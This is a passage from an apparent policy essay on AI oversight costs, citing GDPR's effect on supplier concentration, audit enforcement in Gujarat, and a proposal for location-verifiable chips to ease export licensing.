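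Oversight also burdens smaller companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites that had to comply used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market among those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. The websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, probably in part because well-known ones seemed safer. Accredited audits could have the same effect if AI customers come to trust only the vendors that can afford the best-known auditor.

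Weak enforcement also hurts honest firms. In Gujarat's ordinary audit system, an auditor who measured properly had to compete with others who sold a clean report for less. An exporter that turns away a suspicious order loses the sale to one that asks no questions. Better checks would remove some of that disadvantage. More paperwork for everyone would add to it, because honest exporters would have more forms to complete and smugglers could easily falsify theirs.

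IAPS argues that chips with a verifiable location would reduce the need for country-wide licence rules, such as the one that now covers Malaysia and Thailand. BIS could test this by granting quicker licences to customers whose chips respond to a nearby landmark server every day. It would still have to ask them who rents the chips.
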